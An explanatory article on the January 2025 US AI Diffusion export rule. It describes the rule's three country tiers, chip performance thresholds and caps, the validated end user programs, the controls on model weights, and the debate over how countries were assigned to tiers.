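# The three country tiers of the January 2025 AI Diffusion rule

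## What the AI Diffusion rule was

The AI Diffusion rule was a United States export regulation of January 2025 that set the terms on which companies could supply the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, released it a week before President Joe Biden left office, under the title *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and journalists call Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. Tier 1, the US and 18 allies, had nearly free access to the chips. Tier 2, usually reported as about 120 countries, could buy them up to a national cap. Tier 3, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal.

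The tiers are no longer law, and nobody enforced the caps. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not apply the rule, and it formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

### How a US export license works

An export license is permission from BIS to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Most goods don't need one. Exporters check whether theirs do on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology. *Part 738* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the licensing rules, divides the list into ten categories numbered 0 to 9, with electronics in Category 3 and computers in Category 4. Each entry has a code. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and the circuit boards and computers that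 contain them under 4A090.

Export controls depend on the destination as much as the item. For most goods, BIS tells exporters in its *Country guidance* to consult a chart that pairs the reason for controlling an item with the country where it is going. For AI chips, BIS wrote the list of countries into the regulation itself, and it changed that list in January 2025.

Officials review an export license application from a stated starting point. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can show why they should grant it. Some shipments need no application because they fall under a license exception, a standing permission to export if the parties meet set conditions. Whether an exception is available usually depends on BIS's country groups, which are lettered and numbered lists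 of countries. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, the groups are used mainly to determine whether exceptions are available.

BIS's control continues after a chip leaves the US. Shipping the chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and handing it to a new user within the same foreign country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require its own license.

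Many of the chips never touch American soil in the first place. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs them in California and has them manufactured mostly in Taiwan. US law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats certain foreign-made goods as if they were American. In the version that BIS (2025) adopted for the AI Diffusion rule, a foreign-made advanced chip falls under US control if it meets either of two tests:

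- The chip is the direct product of listed US technology or software, for example American chip-design programs.
- The chip comes from a factory that is itself a direct product of such technology, or that has a major piece of equipment of which this is true.

Since leading chip factories everywhere rely on American tools, few advanced AI chips fall outside both tests. But until January 2025, the foreign direct product rule covered only chips bound for certain countries or companies. The AI Diffusion rule extended it to chips bound for "any location worldwide". Without that change, a worldwide license requirement would have missed most of the chips it was meant to cover.

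### What counts as an advanced AI chip

Training or running an AI model comes down to a vast number of multiplications and additions, and the chips that dominate the work, graphics processing units (GPUs), do many thousands of them at once. To draw a legal line between these chips and ordinary ones, BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak operations per second, in trillions} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

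A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Multiplying by the bit length keeps the result about the same whichever precision the manufacturer chooses, because a chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, was the usual yardstick when BIS wrote the rule. The hardware reference page *Peak FLOPS* gives the numbers for its peak speed. The chip has 528 "tensor cores", units built for this kind of arithmetic, and each performs 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. That makes 540,672 operations per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip reaches about 989.4 trillion operations per second, and

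$$989.4 \times 16 \approx 15{,}830 \text{ TPP.}$$

Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. BIS does not use this higher figure. The official figures for the caps are consistent with the same calculation. The rule allowed each Tier 2 country 790 million TPP, which the White House fact sheet described as 50,000 "advanced GPUs". That is 15,800 TPP per chip, so the unnamed GPU was evidently an H100 or something very close to it.

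Paragraph "a" of 3A090 covers the most tightly controlled chips, those with a TPP of at least 4,800. Smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualify if their performance per square millimeter is high enough. An H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Paragraph "b" covers weaker chips. BIS extended its license requirement to the whole world only for paragraph "a" chips.

Exporters calculate a shipment's TPP by adding up the TPP of its chips. A server with eight H100s comes to about 127,000 TPP, and BIS required applicants to state the total on the license application. Because the caps were also set in TPP, a country that bought a newer model with twice the H100's score would reach its cap with half as many chips as if it had bought H100s.

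### The licensing map before January 2025

BIS first restricted exports of these chips in October 2022, targeting China. A year later it rewrote the controls, keeping the aim of limiting China's military modernization but requiring a license for many more countries from 17 November 2023 (BIS 2023). Exports to any country in the existing country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 needed a license unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6.

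Group D is the list of countries that worry US officials, with one column for each kind of worry. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) has the membership as of January 2024:

- D:1 is about national security. China, Russia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam were in it.
- D:4 is about missile technology and took in much of the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.
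- D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau, a Chinese territory with its own entry in the tables, was in D:1 and D:4 but not in D:5, which is why the chip rules always name it separately.

A:5 and A:6 have no official titles, but both list countries that BIS trusts with easier terms. A:5 had 37 members, including Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, India and most of the European Union. A:6 had eight, including Israel, Singapore, Taiwan and Mexico.

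The exemption for these favored groups had very little effect by the end of 2024, since hardly any favored country was on the lists that triggered the license requirement. Israel was the only country to benefit, according to the November 2024 tables in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. It was in D:4 because of missile technology and in A:6 as a partner, so chips could go there without a license.

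The resulting restrictions covered a belt of countries from the Middle East through Central Asia to China, plus scattered countries elsewhere. BIS reviewed license applications for Saudi Arabia or Vietnam under a presumption of approval, and applications for China and the rest of D:5 under a presumption of denial. A company could not get the presumption of approval by taking delivery elsewhere if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Ordinary buyers in countries outside the restricted group, such as Poland, India, Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, needed no license, however many chips they ordered.

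### What the rule changed

Under the AI Diffusion rule, BIS required a license to export the stronger class of chips "to or within any destination worldwide", rather than only to a list of restricted country groups. The closest allies received a license exception, and the middle group received a presumption of approval up to a cap. For weaker chips, the license requirement still applied only to the earlier country groups, according to a summary of the changes on the website Trade Compliance Resource Hub.

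| Group | How the regulation identifies it | Members | Starting point for the stronger chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Paragraph (a) of Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | License exception |
| Tier 2 | "All other destinations" | Every country in neither of the other groups, such as Brazil, India, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | Presumption of approval up to a national cap |
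| Tier 3 | Macau and Country Group D:5 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other arms-embargoed countries | Presumption of denial |

The US appears on its own list because BIS applied the list to buyers' headquarters as well as to places of delivery. For example, a data center in Germany could not receive chips under the Tier 1 exception if its parent company was headquartered in India.

The rule changed little for China, which already faced a presumption of denial. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licenses since 2023, and the rule added a cap. All 18 allies in Tier 1 came from the 45 countries in BIS's favored groups A:5 and A:6. The change was greatest for the other 27, which had needed no license and now had a national cap. They included Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel and Singapore.

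The label "tier" came from outside readers of the rule. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risk, described the rule as a "three-tier" framework, and Morrison Foerster called it "tiered". In the provisions that sort countries, BIS instead used the three formulas in the table's second column. The announcements of the rule did not use the word either. In them, officials wrote of "allies and partners" and "arms-embargoed countries" and gave the middle group no name. The label is accurate enough as shorthand, though it can suggest a ranking of countries by trustworthiness that the regulation does not spell out.

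BIS also used the rule to introduce the first US export control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. The control applied only to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

### Purpose and timetable

One of the Biden administration's two main reasons for the rule was to keep powerful AI away from adversaries. In the rule, BIS cited assessments by the US intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could make it easier for non-experts to build chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The White House also said the rule would thwart chip smuggling and close loopholes in the earlier controls.

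The second reason was that the White House wanted to avoid "offshoring" AI while making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". In BIS's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the infrastructure for training the most advanced models should remain in the US and closely allied countries, while other countries got the benefits of American AI.

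This second aim explains the rule's reach better than the first. If BIS had worried only about chips reaching China through other countries, it could have added the most likely transit countries to the 2023 list. Capping nearly every country outside a group of 19 makes more sense if BIS also wanted to limit how much of the world's AI computing power sat outside that group.

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025 and published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January. It was an "interim final rule", which lets an agency put a regulation into force before taking public comments. The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, because BIS wanted to give companies time to study a regulation with worldwide reach. Comments were due the same day. The license exceptions were available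 immediately so that companies ready to use them could do so, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Some of the security standards for approved data centers had a later compliance date, 15 January 2026.

Because of the long lead time, the decision to enforce the rule fell to Donald Trump's administration. Biden's term ended on 20 January, nearly four months before any exporter would have had to comply.

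## What each tier allowed

BIS wrote the rule's limits as amounts of TPP, such as 26,900,000 and 5,064,000,000, which are easier to follow as numbers of chips. An H100 scores about 15,830 TPP. Dividing by 15,825 instead, a difference due to rounding, converts the limits that BIS scheduled for approved data centers into exactly 40,000 chips, 60,000 chips and so on, up to 320,000. BIS evidently started with round numbers of H100s and multiplied, so dividing a limit by 15,825 gives roughly the number of chips its officials had in mind.

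### Tier 1: no license, but a certificate

The rule added little more than paperwork for most buyers in Tier 1. Section 740.27 of the export regulations created a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The exception let a company ship any number of advanced chips to a buyer in a listed country without a license, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries.

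Before the first shipment, the seller had to get a signed certificate from the buyer, which for this purpose meant the company that would own the chips. One certificate covered all later shipments. In it, the buyer agreed not to do any of the following without permission from BIS:

- pass the chips to a use or user that the export regulations prohibit
- pass them to a company located or headquartered outside Tier 1
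- rent them to such a company for training a controlled AI model, meaning one whose weights would need an export license

The clause on renting chips was narrow and left most remote use unrestricted. For example, an Indian company could still rent H100s in a German data center to run an existing model or train one below the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold. BIS's limits applied mainly to who owned the chips and where they were.

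The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP in total, or about 16,000 H100s:

$$\frac{253{,}000{,}000}{15{,}825} \approx 15{,}990$$

Some buyers in Tier 1 could not use the exception, usually because their parent companies were based elsewhere. The seller could then apply for a license, which officials would review under a presumption of approval.

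### Tier 2: a national cap

Sellers needed a license for all but the smaller orders to Tier 2 countries. Officials would review applications under a presumption of approval until BIS had licensed 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, to the country. After that, the rule called for a "policy of denial". The 790 million TPP was a single total for 2025 through 2027. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward it. Chips that later broke or left the country stopped counting, because the cap applied to the stock installed there. BIS planned to post running totals on its website. It first gave 1 January 2025 as the start of the count, but by February had changed this to 13 January, the day the rule took effect.

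Each application had to include a purchase order or a similar contract, and a license generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. Both conditions made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allocation for chips it might never buy.

Every country in Tier 2 started with the same allocation, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could license as many chips as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people. The cap was therefore very tight for some countries and hardly constrained others.

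A government could raise its country's cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS would then add the country to paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5 and increase its allocation by up to 100%. The maximum was 1.58 billion TPP, or about 99,800 H100s at 15,825 TPP each. The paragraph (b) list was empty when BIS published the rule. A company that wanted to sell more than the cap allowed could prompt talks by naming officials in the foreign government for BIS to contact.

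### Small orders and other exceptions

A Tier 2 buyer could avoid both the license and the cap if it wanted few enough chips. Under section 740.29, each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license:

$$\frac{26{,}900{,}000}{15{,}825} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ H100s}$$

BIS counted only licensed chips toward a country's allocation, so these orders did not reduce it. In principle, 100 buyers in one country could have imported 170,000 H100s in a year this way, more than three times the national cap.

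BIS attached conditions that made it harder to split up one large purchase. The "buyer" was the ultimate parent company, so all its subsidiaries shared one allowance. The buyer had to certify that it had not already reached the limit. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor, and had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

The rule contradicts itself on who could use this exception. In section 740.29, BIS excluded only Tier 3 countries and companies headquartered in them. But section 740.2, which restricts license exceptions in general, lists those available for advanced chips going to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and omits the small-order exception. Read literally, that omission shut out buyers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It may have been an oversight, since BIS mentioned no such exclusion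 when it explained the exception.

Two other exceptions kept ordinary business outside the cap. Private companies outside Tier 3 could receive chips without a license in order to develop, manufacture or store them, as long as they did not train AI models on them. This protected supply chains that run through Tier 2 countries. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as high-end gaming cards, could also go to buyers outside Tier 3 without a license.

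### Validated end users

A company that needed more than 1,700 H100s a year and did not want to compete for a share of the national cap could ask BIS to approve it in advance as a validated end user. Sellers could then supply its approved data centers without a license for each shipment. BIS offered a "national" and a "universal" version of this status.

National status was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside Tier 3. It covered one country at a time, and BIS limited how much computing power the company could have installed there:

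| Period | Limit per company per country (TPP) | Divided by 15,825 (H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
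| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Each quarter's limit is a running total that includes chips from earlier quarters. BIS set the limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

A validated company's chips did not count against the national cap. In its questions and answers, BIS gave the example of a company called ABC. Chips that ABC bought under ordinary licenses counted against the host country's allocation. Once ABC became a national validated end user, it had its own allowance instead.

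By the end of 2025, a single validated company could have had 100,000 H100s in a country where all unvalidated buyers together could license about 50,000. Several validated companies could also operate in the same country, each with its own limit. The national cap would therefore mainly have held back companies that did not seek validation or failed to get it. This was partly deliberate, since BIS wrote that the caps would encourage companies to qualify.

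To qualify, a company's data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security. They could have no windows in the server area, and needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. The company had to stop relying on Chinese suppliers for certain equipment and report its chip inventory twice a year. For national status, it also had to explain how it could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers.

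Approval might also have depended on the company's government. In section 748.15, BIS wrote that the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting national status, but the accompanying guidelines made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility for Tier 2 companies. If officials had followed the guidelines, a company with excellent security could still have had to wait for a diplomatic agreement.

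Universal status was only for companies headquartered in Tier 1. One approval let such a company build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, with 180 days' notice to BIS before chips went to a new site. In return, BIS limited where the company could put its total AI computing power, including that of its parent and subsidiaries:

- at most 25% outside Tier 1
- at most 7% in any one country outside Tier 1
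- for US companies, at most 50% outside the United States

A US cloud company with computing power equal to 1 million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 (25%) in Tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 (7%) in any one of them, such as Malaysia. To use its full 25%, it would have needed at least four Tier 2 countries, since three at 7% each come to only 21%. Because the limits were percentages, a company could place more chips abroad as it grew.

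Both kinds of validated companies also had to agree not to train controlled models outside Tier 1 without permission. They could use a Tier 2 data center to run controlled models, train smaller ones, or fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the computing operations used in its original training.

### Tier 3: a presumption of denial

Tier 3 countries had no allocation. Officials would review every license application for the stronger chips under a presumption of denial, as they had before the rule. Buyers in these countries could not use the small-order exception, and validated end users could not build data centers there.

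BIS kept one older exception for less sensitive products. A seller could notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping weaker chips, or stronger ones not designed or marketed for data centers, and officials would decide whether to allow the shipment. They would consider, among other things, the buyer's military or intelligence ties and whether the buyer planned to combine the chips into a cluster.

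### When location and headquarters point to different tiers

The rule could be hard to apply when a buyer was located in one tier and it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in another. Four example buyers show the possible results.

A French firm in France could sign the certificate and receive any number of chips without a license, because its location and headquarters were both in Tier 1.

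If an Emirati company owned the firm, the Tier 1 exception would not apply. The firm could still buy up to 1,700 H100s a year as a small order, provided the rest of its corporate group had not used the allowance. Its supplier would need a license to sell it more, and two clauses of section 742.6 seem to cover the application. One gives exports to any Tier 1 country a presumption of approval with no cap. The other covers any company whose ultimate parent is based outside Tier 1, and gives a presumption of approval only up to a country allocation.

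Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary of the rule, offers a sensible way to reconcile the clauses: the Tier 1 clause comes first, and the cap applies only to "all other exports". BIS did not address this overlap in its questions and answers, but it wrote that licensed chips count against the "host country's" allocation, and the host country here is France, which had no cap. So the Emirati-owned firm most likely needed a license but could expect to get one, without using any of the United Arab Emirates' allocation.

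The overlap is harder to resolve for a US cloud company in Malaysia. The company could not use the Tier 1 exception for chips, because Malaysia was not on the Tier 1 list. If it applied for a license, one clause gave it a presumption of approval with no cap because of its US headquarters, while another applied Malaysia's cap because of the location. Perkins Coie reads the headquarters clause as taking precedence. Yet under BIS's answer about host countries, the company's chips would still count against Malaysia's allocation. Together, the two interpretations would have let the US company use up the allocation and then keep buying after local firms could not.

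BIS probably did not want that result, which would also have let a US company avoid the 7% limit by applying for ordinary licenses instead of universal status. A large cloud company still had good reason to seek universal status, because it would no longer need a license for each shipment and its chips would not count against Malaysia's cap.

A Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial because BIS, in explaining the rule, applied that presumption to any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 3, wherever it was located, even though the Tier 2 clause mentions deliveries to countries like Malaysia. Such a firm also could not use the small-order exception or obtain validated status. BIS justified its worldwide license requirement partly by citing reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. According to the law firm Holland &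 Knight (2026), the license requirement for these subsidiaries predated the tiers, having begun in November 2023, and BIS used the AI Diffusion rule to move it to a different section for the stronger chips. The requirement also remained in force after BIS decided not to enforce the tiers, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

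### Model weights

A company based in Tier 1 could receive the weights of controlled AI models without a license in any country outside Tier 3. If it stored them outside Tier 1, the facility had to meet BIS's security standards. Under section 742.6, officials would review license applications for all other companies with a presumption of denial.

For model weights, a Polish company in Warsaw and a Chinese company in Shanghai started from the same position. Tier 2 had no allocation or small-order exception for weights, and government assurances could not improve a company's position. BIS explained that anyone who stole a set of weights could copy it and send it anywhere in the world, so a single diversion might be permanent. Quantity limits make sense for chips because a few thousand are not enough to train the largest models, whereas one copy of the weights is enough to run a model.

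Some buyers had better access to weights than to chips, and others the reverse. The US cloud company in Malaysia could store weights there without a license, but needed a license or validated status to obtain large numbers of chips to run them. The Emirati-owned firm in France would probably have received a license for chips, but faced a presumption of denial for weights. BIS's explanation again does not quite match the regulation. In one passage, BIS described a presumption of approval for weights going to any Tier 1 country, but under the regulation, the presumption depended on where the company was headquartered.

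The one remaining difference between Tiers 2 and 3 was that a US company could keep its own model weights in a secure data center in Poland (Tier 2) but not in China (Tier 3). The rule added no restrictions on using a model over the internet, where the customer sends requests and never receives the weights.

BIS also kept the number of controlled models small by excluding published weights and exempting any closed model less capable than the best published one. As published models improved, more closed models would have become exempt. In January 2025, BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

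Under US export law, giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as an export to that person's country. BIS waived the license requirement in such cases for permanent employees of companies headquartered in Tier 1. An Indian engineer at a US AI company could therefore work with model weights that an Indian company could not expect to receive.

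## How countries were placed in the tiers

BIS picked the members of Tier 1 individually, took Tier 3 from an existing list, and left every other country in Tier 2. It gave reasons only for Tier 1, and they were brief.

### The official criteria

In the rule's preamble, BIS described the Tier 1 countries as "low-risk destinations" that met two conditions. Their governments had "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies", and the countries had an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the US and its allies.

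Six pages later, in explaining the exception for model weights, BIS listed the same 19 countries but said the ecosystem only had to encourage uses of AI that might have "significant economic benefits". India and Singapore could easily meet that condition, while the earlier wording about shared interests leaves more room to exclude a country because of its foreign policy.

Law firms paraphrased the conditions differently. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) mentions both measures against diversion and shared security and foreign policy interests. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025) describes Tier 1 countries as having AI ecosystems "unlikely to threaten U.S. national security". Portugal, for example, would presumably pass this much easier test.

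BIS published no threshold for either condition and no findings about individual countries. It wrote that it had spent the past year studying the issue with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies. It also conceded that some risk of diversion existed even in "a U.S. ally with a robust export control system", so the line between Tiers 1 and 2 was a matter of degree. No government had a formal chance to contest its placement before the rule took effect.

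For Tier 3, BIS used an existing arms-embargo list, Country Group D:5, and added Macau. The State Department decides which countries are under embargo, and its list prevails if D:5 differs from it. The department could therefore have moved a country into or out of Tier 3 without any change to the AI Diffusion rule. Cyprus, a member of the European Union, was in D:5 until May 2024. BIS removed it because the State Department had suspended its embargo status, as BIS explained in *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024).

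An arms embargo is only a rough guide to AI risk. Haiti and the Central African Republic were in Tier 3 with China and Russia because all four were under US arms embargoes, and BIS gave no AI-specific reason for treating them alike.

### How many countries were in each tier

Tier 3 had 24 members: 23 embargoed countries and Macau. Mayer Brown also counts 23 embargoed countries, but its footnote names 24 because it still includes Cyprus.

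BIS did not list the members of Tier 2, but its country groups make it possible to count them. In the November 2024 version, BIS named 200 different destinations in Groups B and D, which together cover nearly the whole world. Subtracting the 19 members of Tier 1 and the 24 members of Tier 3 gives

$$200 - 19 - 24 = 157.$$

A few of these are not independent countries, such as Aruba and Curaçao, which belong to the Kingdom of the Netherlands. Counting only members of the United Nations gives a similar result. Of its 193 members, 18 were in Tier 1 (the whole Tier 1 list except Taiwan) and 23 were in Tier 3, which leaves 152 in Tier 2.

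The usual figure of about 120, given for example in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, is therefore more than 30 too low. It may be an estimate that leaves out very small states, but BIS included them, giving Tuvalu and Vatican City allocations of about 50,000 H100s each.

### No existing group matches Tier 1

If BIS based Tier 1 on an existing alliance or trade list, the two should have similar members. The table compares Tier 1 with five possible sources: the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, NATO, the EU, and BIS's two groups of favored countries, A:5 and A:6.

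| Group | Members besides the US | In Tier 1 | In Tier 2 | Tier 1 allies outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| NATO | 31 | 12 | 19 | 6 |
| EU | 27 | 10 | 17 | 8 |
| A:5 | 37 | 17 | 20 | 1 |
| A:6 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 17 |

The Five Eyes was the only group whose members were all in Tier 1, but without the United States it accounts for only four of the 18 allies. Membership in Country Group A:5 came closest to being a requirement for Tier 1, since every Tier 1 ally except Taiwan belonged to it. But membership was not enough, because more than half of the group was in Tier 2.

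Membership in export control regimes does not explain the tiers any better. Governments agree to control sensitive goods through four main regimes, one each for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related goods. According to BIS's tables, 17 of the 18 Tier 1 allies belonged to all four, while the other, Taiwan, belonged to none. Twelve Tier 2 countries also belonged to all four, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, whose entries in the tables are identical to Germany's.

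Two think tanks have explained the makeup of Tier 1 in similar ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as the Five Eyes plus major partners with key roles in the AI supply chain. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), written by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), divides it into Five Eyes partners, close Western allies and "semiconductor heavyweights" such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. The CSIS categories fit the Asian members well but are less helpful in Europe, where "close Western allies" has to include Ireland, which is neutral and outside NATO, but not Portugal, a founding member of NATO.

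*The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), an article in the magazine The Diplomat, offers a more political explanation: the 18 allies had explicitly aligned their China policies with Washington's. This is close to BIS's condition about shared interests, but it doesn't explain why Lithuania was in Tier 2. Lithuania had taken a hard line on China, and Beijing restricted trade with it after it let Taiwan open a representative office there under the name "Taiwanese" in 2021.

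### The hard cases

South Korea was an easy choice for Tier 1. It is a US treaty ally, belongs to all four regimes and makes much of the memory used in AI chips. Taiwan looks weaker on paper, since it has no formal diplomatic relations with the US and belongs to none of the regimes. But most advanced AI chips are made there, and it would have been odd to cap the sale of chips to the place that manufactures them. (The rule's exception for manufacturing would have protected the factories either way.)

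CSIS suggests that an unofficial "secondary filter" affected the placement of Poland and the Baltic states. In its account, Washington wanted partners that were not only loyal allies but also had reexport controls and enforcement that matched its own. CSIS adds that US officials saw some close partners in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as diversion risks. This explanation is plausible and fits BIS's condition about preventing diversion, but it is an analyst's inference, and BIS published nothing that would confirm it.

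CSIS attributes Switzerland's placement to its neutrality and India's to its history of nonalignment, its refusal to join either side in the Cold War. Neutrality can't have been decisive, because Ireland is also neutral and was in Tier 1. India's case is somewhat clearer because, unlike the 17 allies that belonged to all four export control regimes, it was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

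Israel and Singapore belonged to none of the regimes. Singapore is also one of the world's busiest ports, which makes it a natural place to reroute goods. Either fact could justify Tier 2 under the diversion condition. But Taiwan didn't belong to any of the regimes either, and BIS still put it in Tier 1, so BIS must have given more weight to something else, most likely Taiwan's role in making chips.

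### A divided European Union

BIS put ten EU countries in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2. All 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004 were in Tier 2, along with Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

The tiers split the EU's single market, within which goods normally move without customs checks. A German company that had bought chips under the Tier 1 exception could have moved them from Berlin to Paris, but would have needed US permission to move a large number to Warsaw. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the rule as fracturing the EU's internal market.

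The official criteria also do not easily explain the split among EU countries. These countries share a regulation on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, so their formal measures against diversion are largely the same. However, national authorities issue the licenses and enforce the rules, and some do so better than others. BIS could have defended the split if it was relying on these differences, but it published no evidence of them.

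The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected on the day of the announcement. In a joint statement, commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that letting the whole EU buy chips without limits was in the US interest. Poland's government also criticized its placement. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel "bitterly" slighted because they had strongly supported US security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

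### One tier, two starting points

Tier 2 combined countries that US export controls had previously treated differently. Under the November 2024 country groups, exports of advanced AI chips to 22 of its 157 members already required a license. These included the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Exports to the other 135, including Poland, did not require one.

For Poland, the rule only added restrictions, but the UAE was already used to waiting for US approval. According to CSIS, it had spent months negotiating deals such as a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42. The rule offered the UAE a published allowance and a route to validated status. CSIS thought the UAE was well placed to obtain that status and would welcome its clarity. CSIS also expected some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia to benefit from the exception for small orders, though this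 depended on how BIS resolved the rule's contradiction about who could use the exception. US policy toward the UAE later became friendlier, and by August 2026 BIS had moved it from Group D to Group A.

Malaysia probably had the most to lose. Advanced chips could previously be exported there without a license, and its data centers were growing quickly. CSIS cites projections by the research firm SemiAnalysis that their capacity would rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. That would make Malaysia the third-largest data center country, after the United States and China, as early as 2026.

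### The argument for tiers

The case for sorting countries into tiers holds only if the risk of diversion differs from country to country, a list can capture the difference well enough, and caps on the middle group would reduce diversion without driving buyers to China.

It is hard to dispute that the risk of diversion differs between countries. CSIS reports, for example, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Leasing is not legally diversion, because the chips stay where they are, but the expected lease shows how much Chinese demand there was in the country.

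A critic could argue that the danger comes from particular buyers. BIS's evidence concerned foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which already needed a license wherever they were, while a national cap also restricts local firms with no Chinese connections. CSIS gives the best answer, which is that officials cannot police every buyer, so the caps were meant to reduce the surplus of chips that might eventually reach China. This argument is reasonable for Malaysia but much weaker for Portugal, where BIS pointed to no diversion.

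The weakest of the three claims is that a list of countries can serve as a proxy for risk. A list lets exporters look up a country in seconds and saves officials from reassessing the whole country for each application. But countries with the same formal commitments, such as Germany and Poland, ended up in different tiers. A defender would say that BIS also had to judge how well governments keep their commitments, perhaps using intelligence it could not publish. Even if that is true, a government in Tier 2 couldn't tell what it needed to improve, although the tiers were supposed to give governments and companies a reason to tighten their security.

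The claim about China was the most disputed. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Heim (2025) asked more broadly whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem. The Diplomat considered the rule very unlikely to work and thought it might have the opposite of its intended effect. CSIS warned of a "Third Way", in which some Tier 2 countries, rather than simply switching to Chinese suppliers, would jointly build less advanced AI systems that did not depend on Washington. These countries would also have a reason to favor models with published weights, which the rule did not control and to which China was the leading contributor.

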